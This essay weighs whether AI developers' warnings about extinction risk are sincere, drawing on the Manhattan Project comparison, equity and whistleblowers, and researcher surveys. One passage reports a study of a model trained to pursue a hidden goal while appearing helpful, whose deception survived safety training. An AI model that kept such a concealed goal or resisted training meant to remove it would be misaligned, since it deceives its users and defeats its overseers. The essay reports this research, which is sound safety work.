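Research funding should be judged by totals as well as shares. Suppose a field has $10 million a year, all of it for studying present harms, and a donor who worries about extinction adds another $10 million. The share going to present harms falls from 100 percent to 50, but nobody studying them has lost funding. If instead an existing funder moves $3 million of the original $10 million to extinction risk, the share falls only to 70 percent, but work on present harms loses $3 million. A new donor could also crowd out that work by hiring away the people who do it, since expertise is harder to expand than a budget. Finding out which of these has happened would require grant records and career histories from before and after 2023. Swoboda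 and colleagues observe only in general terms that organisations working on AI ethics have kept their funding.

Warnings about AI could divert attention without anyone planning it, and using them deliberately for that purpose would be risky. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a company warning of catastrophe is likely to face more regulation now, because frightened voters and politicians don't limit their concern to hypothetical systems. Malone News reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026. A company hoping to avoid a privacy law would not normally want to start a debate about banning its main research goal.

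## How AI developers compare themselves to the Manhattan Project

Danger could bring AI developers money and favorable laws, and it also makes their work feel important. Critics accuse developers of having a Manhattan Project self-image, meaning that they see themselves as a small group of scientists building something as momentous and dangerous as the atomic bomb. On this view, developers need AI to be dangerous because they would otherwise be ordinary programmers writing ordinary software.

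Saying that AI developers have a "Manhattan Project" self-image is a claim about their psychology, and people often compare AI with the bomb without making that claim. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what nuclear history can teach us about AI. Many discuss policy, including whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz also mentions calls for a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project. Other works use nuclear history to argue about risk, treating nuclear weapons as the best precedent for a technology that could kill people on a global scale.

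Some nuclear comparisons are about policy rather than the speaker's self-image. A senator who wants a state-run crash programme to build AI isn't claiming to be Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. Amodei was arguing about exports when he likened selling Nvidia's chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, though the technology commentator M.G. Siegler thinks such comparisons have gone too far.

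Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons are very different, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, conclude that rivals won't accept an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. That lesson holds even if AI is nothing like a bomb. The same argument can't justify AI developers' "Manhattan Project" self-image, which is flattering only if the resemblance is close.

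### What developers have said

The best evidence of the Manhattan Project self-image comes from Anthropic. In the New York Times article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) reported that some employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers and that Richard Rhodes's 1986 history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was popular at the company. The book is still popular there, according to The Information's newsletter *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*, which includes a visit to Rhodes. Anthropic's book club ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to the club.

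Amodei counts the book among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, and in 1945 he organised a petition to restrain its use against Japan. Someone who wants both to build a dangerous technology and to control it could take encouragement from him, but perhaps not much, given the results of his work. Hatz cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace, which found that Szilard's early efforts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success at best.

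When people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The New York Times reported in May 2023, when Hinton left Google, that he no longer said this. He had used the line to explain his curiosity, and he gave it up when he became more frightened. If comparing himself to Oppenheimer had made him more afraid, one would expect him to use the comparison more as his fear grew.

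Altman fits the critics' description better. In 2019 he told the New York Times that the Manhattan Project had the level of ambition OpenAI aspired to, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. In July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he compared AI developers to the scientists who watched the first atomic test and wondered what they had done. He had also been talking about testing GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later. GPT-5 did better than its predecessors on many tests, but many users disliked it, and few people saw its release as comparable to the first atomic test. Some users found it colder than an older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for paying customers within days. Altman's remark was good publicity, whatever he intended. It is also decent evidence that people inside a lab can overestimate how important their next product will seem to everyone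 else.

In an October 2026 interview, Vanity Fair's editor raised Oppenheimer with Sam Altman again. The Mint opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* quotes his reply that AI was "a collective effort" by "a relatively small number of brilliant scientists and engineers". That does not describe the Manhattan Project well, since it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

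Interviewers prompted some of these comparisons. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out in July 2023, and for months journalists routinely mentioned it to AI researchers. *AI researchers' challenges*, by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, describes the pressure on the top labs to compare themselves to the Manhattan Project.

Statements from a few executives and reporters also can't establish how thousands of employees see themselves. Roose wrote that "some" people made the comparison, and he spoke mostly to people the company had let him meet. A hundred books would be one for every 25 people in a company of 2,500, and employees can read about Oppenheimer without comparing themselves to him. The staff letter of July 2026, which Fortune (2026) reports was signed by Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, is broader evidence of concern about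 risk, but it doesn't show whether the signers see themselves as historical figures.

The mood seems to vary too. Roose found that dread was a dominant theme of his conversations, yet Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, told him he was "actually not too concerned". More recently, Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, wrote in The Free Press that some people around her fear what they are making, but that largely "their days are good and full". If people in this community were competing over who was most tormented, they would presumably describe themselves more gloomily.

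### Three effects the self-image could have

Critics mostly assume that the self-image inflates the danger, because someone who likes feeling like Oppenheimer will accept evidence that AI could be catastrophic more readily than evidence that it couldn't. If so, we would expect developers to become less afraid after they leave the lab and no longer have that role. We would also expect them to favor the view that the danger is large but the right people can still prevent it, since there is little heroism in working on a tiny risk or one that nobody can prevent.

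Amodei's published views fit well with the theory that a Manhattan Project self-image drives AI developers' concern about safety. He puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 percent. *The Adolescence of Technology* treats powerful AI as a rite of passage for humanity, calls belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and sets out to make "a battle plan" against the risks. But someone without vanity would write much the same if he thought the danger was serious and avoidable. The theory also fits poorly with the views of Yudkowsky, who thinks building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone and wants the labs to stop.

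The self-image could instead help developers justify building AI, on the reasoning that if somebody is going to make the bomb, it had better be them. Fortune (2026), reporting on Coxon's resignation, describes the theory that a lab should get there first because no rival will act as responsibly. This justification doesn't require exaggerating the danger, since a real danger supports it just as well. If developers do reason this way, we would expect them to keep building whatever risk they estimate, think the worst of their competitors, and find a new reason to continue if the old one no longer applies.

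The "better us" argument also depends on someone else being worse, and there is some evidence that AI developers see their rivals this way. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* reports that Amodei has compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. He has also likened rival labs to tobacco companies. He may well have been joking about Hitler, but the Manhattan Project scientists feared the actual Hitler, who was a far greater threat than Sam Altman.

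The justification for racing also depends on a lab getting far enough ahead to be careful. Hatz describes a 2022 study in which the philosopher Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, an AI lab's key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A lab that planned to win the race and do the safety work at the end would have very little time to do it.

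The comparison might also make staff take real hazards seriously. Someone who has just read 900 pages about physicists who built a weapon and lost control of it may be more inclined to check what her own model can do. If so, we would expect developers to look for specific hazards before anyone requires it, accept delays when they find one, and stop worrying when a check finds none.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from July 2023, describes a meeting at Anthropic that a reporter attended. Evan Hubinger was planning to build a version of Claude with a secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to do what the user asked. He wanted to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that the deception would survive, since training might destroy simple deception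 because it is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did disappear, they might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Kaplan was openly considering a reassuring result, which people attached to the danger shouldn't want to do. Hubinger's reply is good scientific practice, but someone whom no result could reassure would also say it. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, reported that standard safety training did not remove deceptive behaviour they had deliberately trained into models.

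Other behaviour is hard to classify. Amodei wrote early OpenAI memos on computers with no internet connection, to keep hackers out, and The Information reports that he worried about getting kidnapped in China. This might reflect vigilance or a high opinion of his own work. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model fits vigilance best, because a lab relying on the licence should slow down only when its rivals do. But six weeks is short enough that the licence could still explain the rest of the company's behaviour.

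One person could show all of these effects, but only exaggeration makes her warning less credible. If developers use the danger to justify their work, their warning could be entirely accurate even as they make things worse. Proof that they do this would give the public another reason to worry.

### Why believers end up in the same building

The self-image may also affect who joins a lab. Suppose that one engineer in ten is deeply worried about AI, and that worried engineers are six times as likely as the others to join a certain company. Then 40 percent of its staff will already be deeply worried when they arrive, and a visitor could easily mistake their worry for an effect of working there.

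Dylan Matthews, a Vox reporter, suggested in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* that many people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic went into AI because they thought it could be very dangerous. If that is right, their jobs can't have been what first made them afraid. The jobs could still keep the fear going, because someone who has moved city, taken a job and made most of her friends on the assumption that AI is dangerous will find it awkward to decide that it isn't.

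Labs use their mission to recruit. In July 2025, when Meta was offering AI engineers enormous sums, Amodei said it was trying to buy something money can't, "alignment with the mission". TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures from the venture firm SignalFire for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, Anthropic still had 80 percent of its hires, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

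The retention figures only weakly support the importance of mission, because Google DeepMind's retention rate is nearly the same as Anthropic's and it says much less about catastrophe. The eight-to-one figure is stronger evidence, but Anthropic was also a fast-growing start-up whose employees could expect their shares to rise in value. In Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that mission and culture matter more when companies offer broadly similar pay. He also thought that engineers tend to follow whichever company has the best model at the time.

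Values seemed to matter in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon and OpenAI signed a deal with it. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic, praising its talent and values and saying that many of the people he most trusted had already moved there. Following trusted colleagues in this way is how groups of like-minded people form. Amodei said that leading with values had let Anthropic build a team that "really believes in what we're doing". He was speaking at a Morgan Stanley technology conference, and investors may like to hear that staff believe in their work.

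Status matters inside these groups too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, but according to Mint's account of the feud, they had also been fighting about power and credit. People can care about safety and also want the credit for it. A group that admires seriousness about catastrophe may respect a frightening argument more than an equally good reassuring one. Members who want to rise would then learn to make frightening arguments without being told to. A group of sceptics could just as easily favour reassuring ones.

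Some of these norms are older than the labs. Religion News Service (2026) presents the account of philosopher Émile Torres, who traces the AI race to a family of quasi-religious ideologies that Torres groups under the acronym TESCREAL. One of them holds that the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours, would be good and that people should help bring it about. Yudkowsky wrote that in 2000, but has since decided that it would probably kill everyone. A wish to belong to a movement that was about to save the world doesn't alone explain this change, because his original view already offered him that. However, AI is the most important thing in history on both views.

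### "A nice house and car"

*Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a less romantic explanation of why people build something they fear. Michael Nielsen is a scientist who has worked on AI and, in the 1990s, at Los Alamos. At a party he met a senior person from a well-known AI start-up who volunteered that humanity had about a 50 percent chance of extinction from AI. Nielsen asked why they worked at an AI start-up, then. The person said that in the meantime they got to have "a nice house and car".

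This is only one anecdote, though Nielsen says he has had milder versions of the conversation several times. He doesn't accuse these people of inventing the danger. He finds some of their reasons for continuing carefully thought out, but all too often the reasons seem self-serving or self-deceiving. The person at the party admitted a selfish reason for taking the job. That counts against the 50 percent estimate only if the person had to believe the estimate to get the house, and most employers will pay an engineer who thinks AI is safe.

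Cal Newport puts much more weight on ideology. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI's experimenters added dangerous features to ordinary AI agents, removed restrictions and contained them poorly, because they were desperate to do well on a hacking test that they saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He thinks the experimenters probably justified it as serving the grander goal of "summoning a digital God".

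Newport's account is an unusually strong version of the licence because it adds a promise of salvation to the threat of disaster. It also assumes that the developers are sincere. He allows that OpenAI might have wanted a good score to help sell its shares, but says that the more he talks to people connected with the labs, the more he thinks futurist ideas drive their irresponsible behaviour. This is very different from his complaint about "doom trolling", and it is hard to check because he doesn't name his sources. Companies with no interest in a digital God have also cut corners on safety when rushed.

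He separately argues that the labs don't know how to build superintelligence and are many technical innovations away from it. If he is right, the developers are wrong about the danger, whatever led them to fear it. But he needs evidence about the technology to support this argument, and the word "God" isn't such evidence.

### What happened in the original case

If a sense of historic importance tends to make people imagine dangers that aren't real, it should have affected the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, to whom AI developers compare themselves. In one famous instance, they seem to have imagined such a danger.

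In the summer of 1942, while a group around Oppenheimer was working out the theory of the bomb at Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough they can fuse, which releases energy. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this, and if the fusion then heated the surrounding air faster than the heat could escape, the reaction would spread around the world. So everything depended on one ratio:

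energy gained from fusion ÷ energy lost as radiation

The fire could sustain itself only if the ratio was above 1. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon found that the ratio was far too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, using assumptions that favoured ignition. Even then, the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains, so the ratio was at most about 0.63.

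According to Mint's column on Altman, opponents of AI regulation like this story, because it suggests that "exotic fears" come with every breakthrough and then go away. The column replies that only a few of the scientists had the fear, and that Oppenheimer dismissed it after consulting others and reviewing their calculations. This seems the better reading. The fear didn't go away because people got used to the technology. Somebody did the sums. Being important didn't stop the physicists from accepting the good news either, which is a point against the inflation theory. (Nor did it make them infallible. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had misjudged how one of the ingredients would behave.)

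The same group also correctly feared an arms race. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the chairman, James Franck, urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report described them as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind didn't know about, which expresses the self-image at least as clearly as any AI company has. The report said that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, had expected it to take much longer.

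Manhattan Project physicists who thought their work momentous were wrong to fear extinction but right to fear an arms race. Their high opinion of their work didn't help distinguish the justified fear from the mistaken one. Counting only the physicists would also be misleading, since many people have wrongly thought their work momentous. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

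The history is more damaging for the developers' licence to build. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up, and he left Los Alamos. Historians usually call him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. In a memoir that Nielsen recommends, Rotblat recalls asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers. Nearly everyone carried on after the original justification had expired, as we would expect if the licence were at work. That should bother anyone at a lab who says she would stop if the reason for racing went away.

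Rotblat's departure also didn't slow the project. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* takes the Manhattan Project to show that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore responsibility. The New Republic is more fatalistic about AI, arguing that if the people at the labs wanted to stop, staff would defect to competitors, investors would sue and China would continue. The history of the Manhattan Project suggests something in between. Szilard's 1939 letter helped start the American programme, but his 1945 petition never reached President Truman. Scientists had a good deal of influence over whether the project began but very little over how it ended, which is a bad sign for people who join an AI lab to steer it later.

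### Where the comparison breaks down

Rhodes doesn't seem to share the developers' view of their place in history. He told The Information that he was struck by the "moral panic" over AI (public alarm out of proportion to the threat), which he says comes with every new technology. When the English began burning coal in the 17th century, preachers called it the devil's excrement. He thinks societies slowly tame each technology with social, legal and moral controls. That is an odd lesson to draw from the bomb, which people have not tamed in 80 years. But Rhodes knows the bomb's history better than the developers do, and he evidently doesn't think it obliges anyone to see AI as the bomb's successor.

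The most common objection is that a bomb is a weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. Siegler thinks this difference is enough to defeat the comparison. It does make nuclear policy a poor model for AI, since few people would want to ban a technology that also has ordinary uses such as accounting. But it is less relevant to how dangerous AI is, because a technology with many uses spreads widely and, as Matthews points out, people will be less willing to restrain it.

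A better objection, from Lambert, is that the atomic bomb was a clear target. Physicists understood what it would be almost as soon as they heard about fission, and the theory developed along with the engineering. AI developers don't agree on what they are building or how they would know when they had finished. Lambert also notes that many people on the Manhattan Project thought they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers are pursuing success even though they think it may hurt them. This weakens the most flattering part of the self-image, because the physicists could justify their work by the war, while the labs can point only to competition with each other.

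Private companies started and fund the AI race, unlike the Manhattan Project, which the US government started and ran, and this affects who is to blame. a16z, the venture firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, recounts the scene in *Oppenheimer* in which Truman tells the guilt-ridden physicist that nobody in Hiroshima cares who built the bomb, only who dropped it. The firm says the real meeting was about as hostile. Truman could say this because he had made the decision to drop it. At a frontier lab, the same people decide whether to build a model and whether to release it, so they keep both the responsibility and the central role.

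But nobody has found an equivalent of the nitrogen calculation for AI, and this is the most important difference for judging the warnings. Teller's fear could be tested by calculating a ratio, and physicists who disagreed about much else could all find that it was below 1. Lambert's main complaint about AI safety is that it lacks specific measurements that everyone would accept as alarming. Without them, developers who exaggerate the danger and sceptics who dismiss it can't easily find out that they are wrong.

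## Warnings that cost the speaker, and warnings from people with no stake

If AI developers warn about AI for money or to feel important, they should stop when warning harms them more than it benefits them. People who gain neither money nor glory should be less worried than the developers. The warnings should also have begun at about the same time as the rewards. If all three predictions are wrong, this explanation is doubtful, although its defenders could find a way to explain each failure.

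### How much an insincere person would pay

A warning is a costly signal of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would lose more than they gained by giving it.

Suppose that everyone who issues a warning gets a reward *b*, made up of attention, status and any income that follows. Someone who believes the warning also gets *v*, the value to him of having spoken, which might be a clear conscience or a slightly better chance that his children grow up. Speaking costs *c*. An insincere person will speak only if *b* is more than *c*, while a sincere one will speak if *b* + *v* is more than *c*. So a warning separates the two when

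*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*

Suppose a warning brings the speaker fame worth $500,000 but costs $2 million (both numbers are invented). A cynic would lose $1.5 million by issuing it, so he keeps quiet. Only someone who values speaking out at more than $1.5 million goes ahead. If the warning cost $100,000 instead, the cynic would issue it too, and nobody could tell from the warning which kind of speaker had made it.

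People decide whether to speak before they know how things will turn out, so the losses and rewards that matter are the ones the speaker expected, even if they never came. That makes *b* very hard for outsiders to estimate, and most arguments about particular whistleblowers turn out to be about *b*.

### What silence pays

Employees of frontier labs get much of their pay in equity (shares or rights to shares), which vests, or becomes theirs to keep, in instalments as they stay. Anyone who resigns loses the unvested part, whatever her reason for leaving. An employee who stays quiet about her worries keeps her shares, her salary and her friends at work.

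Warnings can also benefit the speaker by bringing attention or a job at a non-profit that works on AI risk. On the theory that danger sells, a warning also raises the company's share price, but a single employee would gain very little from that. Someone with $5 million of shares would gain $50,000 if her warning made the company 1 percent more valuable. For a $2 trillion company, that is an increase of $20 billion, which few people could expect to cause with a post on X. Someone who had just given up all her shares would gain nothing from the increase.

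Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and not to reveal that they had promised. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. When the agreements became public, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Before that, a former employee who said nothing about AI risk might have been unworried, or might have kept quiet to protect equity worth perhaps a million dollars. Silence agreements make a lab's former staff look less worried than they are, which is the opposite of the bias that critics complain about.

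### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton gave up fairly little when he left Google in May 2023, though people often cite his departure as a sacrifice. He was 75, past the age when most people retire, and hardly needed the salary, since Google had bought his small company for $44 million a decade earlier. He also had unusually little to gain, because he already had the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and plenty of invitations to speak. He may still have given up more than he gained, but it's hard to be confident of that, since people don't stop enjoying attention at 75. He told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. Most scientists wouldn't say that to improve their reputation, although a critic could reply that expressing regret implies the work was important.

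Daniel Kokotajlo has a much better claim to have put his own money at risk. He worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo estimated at the time that the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Most people who leave a lab lose shares because they leave, so the loss shows only that they wanted to go. Kokotajlo had already left when OpenAI in effect offered him $2 million not to criticise it. Someone who cared mainly about money would have accepted, but he refused so that he would be free to speak.

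OpenAI backed down a few weeks later and he seems to have kept the equity, so the best-known sacrifice in the field may have cost him nothing. That weakens the evidence only if he foresaw it, and in April 2024 he had no particular reason to expect OpenAI to give in. He has also built a career on his warnings. He founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts where AI is heading, and he says there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone. A critic could count that career as part of his reward, but when he made his choice it was much less certain than the $2 million.

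### Jacob Coxon's two months

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his equity would have vested (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but nobody has published the figure.

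Coxon would have lost those shares even if he had left quietly, so the loss alone is weak evidence that his warning was sincere. The timing is stronger evidence. He resigned two months before he would have received the shares, whereas an employee who wanted fame and money could have waited, collected them and then resigned just as dramatically.

A fame-seeker could still have decided that resigning in September was worth what he would lose. Early that month the attack on Hugging Face was in the news, and Anthropic was about to start selling its shares to investors. By November the share sale and the midterm elections would have been over, and a resignation might have drawn less attention. But he would have needed a lot of confidence, because Coxon's account on X had been almost inactive and nobody could have planned on the audience it eventually reached.

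In a hostile opinion piece, The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, calls the resignation "an op" that Anthropic ran to win regulation and make its product look powerful. The piece makes several points that deserve an answer:

- Coxon was 27, held a junior job and had been at Anthropic for five months at most. The Daily Wire infers that he arrived already planning to quit. His short stay does limit what he can know about Anthropic, and it means he had less to lose than a long-serving employee. But he had reportedly moved there from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety, and somebody who is disappointed in a new job also tends to leave early.
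- Officers of three groups that want AI regulation, one of them Kokotajlo's, reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. All three groups or their affiliates have received grants on the advice of the same fund, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. The speed suggests that some people knew what was coming. That is normal for an announcement that someone has arranged with the Wall Street Journal, and a sincere whistleblower wants an audience at least as much as a fake one does. Tallinn was also paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.
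- Coxon spent nearly three years at OpenAI and may still own shares in it. This is the best of the objections, because nobody has reported that he gave them up. If he has them, he isn't free of a stake. But he also wrote that stopping a global race might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is a strange thing for a shareholder to ask for.

The piece also suggests that Anthropic needed regulation because OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had just overtaken it. If Anthropic planned all this, the plan was reckless, because it risked an $81 billion share sale for publicity the company could have bought. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded that the share offering must be paused until somebody had investigated the whistleblower's claims. The Daily Wire calls the resignation an op but also says that the concerns "still should be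 taken seriously".

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he also said that both companies were downplaying the potential power of what they are building. His account counts against the idea that labs inflate the danger to sell their products, because in that case their staff should sound more frightened in public than in private.

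He could be wrong or lying about this, but Hubinger and Marks, who were in a position to contradict him, backed him up. Both still work at Anthropic, so they hadn't given up anything yet. They risked trouble with their employer and damage to a share sale that would make many of their colleagues rich. Anthropic is unusually tolerant of this sort of talk, so the risk to their jobs was probably small.

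Hubinger also wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that his worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising when AI improves itself. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for making such a system do what people intend, and isn't clearly on track to have one. A salesman would have left out that admission, though the rest could serve as a sales pitch, since it presents the current product as safe and the next one as extremely powerful.

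### Signing a letter with 1,400 other people

Signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 staff letter about slowing automated AI development, required much less sacrifice. The Next Web counted roughly 1,400 signatories, who asked the US government to act but did not have to resign, stop work or give up any shares.

A lab can retaliate against one dissenter, but it can hardly punish several hundred at once, especially when the signers include Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. A junior researcher who signed was agreeing with her boss. A slowdown could eventually reduce the value of her shares, but her signature barely changed the odds of one. An employee with no strong view might well have signed because colleagues had.

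The letter is weak evidence that any particular signer is deeply worried, but better evidence of the general attitude in the labs, because nobody could have collected 1,400 signatures there if people found the idea ridiculous.

Organisers often deliberately make warnings less risky for the speaker. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from 2023, carries a note explaining that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement aims to overcome this. A short text and a long list of famous names make it safe to sign, both for people who were worried but nervous and for people who were only slightly worried. Laws that protect whistleblowers have the same effect. Governor JB Pritzker says that Illinois's new AI Safety Measures Act protects workers who report concerns. That is presumably good for safety, but the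 public will be able to infer a little less from those workers' future warnings about how strongly they feel.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks, including human extinction. Six of them withheld their names. Anonymity protected them from the consequences of speaking out, but it also kept them from getting public recognition, so fame was not their motive.

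Some insiders say their own word should be treated with caution. After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of the big labs. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that when the subject of marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his own work reduced the risk. His work may reduce it, but he would also need to believe that in order to stay.

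A sacrifice like Kokotajlo's shows at most that the speaker believes what he says. Kokotajlo would have done the same if his belief had been mistaken.

### Asking people who don't work at the labs

If Alexander is right that experts with no ties to the big companies are as concerned as those inside them, a stake in a lab can't explain the concern.

He offers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as examples and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until he began warning about AI full-time. Bengio fits better because he spent his career at a university, though he has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI with money from donors who share his fears. Yann LeCun, the third "godfather" of deep learning, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Three people are too few to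 support a general conclusion.

Paul Christiano's career shows how hard it is to find an uninvolved expert. He left OpenAI in 2021, founded a research non-profit and later became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI. In September 2026 he said that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. People like Christiano move between the labs, the government and charities, and they know one another. They may agree because they have looked at the same evidence or because they have had the same friends for 15 years.

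Surveys can reach researchers outside this circle. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals about the future four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different survey, which a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The results of the two surveys differ greatly.

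| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Answers analysed | 1,580 (8.0% of those invited) | 4,260 (4.3%), of whom 3,718 answered the open question |
| Question | How likely is it that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
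| Result | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 3.4% named existential risk |

(Each team gives a higher response rate than the table does. AI Impacts had 2,052 replies, or 10 percent, before it removed people it had invited by mistake. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey.)

The median is the middle answer, so half of AI Impacts' respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more. A minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. Across the three slightly different versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5 percent.

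In London, researchers worried most often about malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Overall, 87 percent said that AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Asking people what worries them most is different from asking how likely a disaster is, so the answers mostly don't conflict. Many middle-aged people would say their biggest health worry is a bad back or poor sleep, and the same people may honestly put their chance of dying of heart disease at 20 percent. Similarly, a researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still be more worried about misinformation, which she is certain is happening now.

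The open question also allowed only one worry, so even a fairly common fear would get few mentions if most people ranked it second or third. But people tend to mention unprompted the risks they think about, and by that measure few researchers were thinking about extinction in the summer of 2024.

The 3 percent figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They categorised them by hand, with separate categories for existential risk (3.4 percent), alignment and control (4.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). An answer like "rogue AI taking over" went into one category, and a fear of giving high-stakes decisions to AI that doesn't share our interests went into another. Together the three come to at most 8.4 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. That would put fear of losing control close to misinformation, though it would still be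 a minority concern. But O'Donovan and colleagues combine four kinds of misuse into a single group with nearly 25 percent, so comparing that figure with 3 percent exaggerates the contrast. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", for much the same reason.

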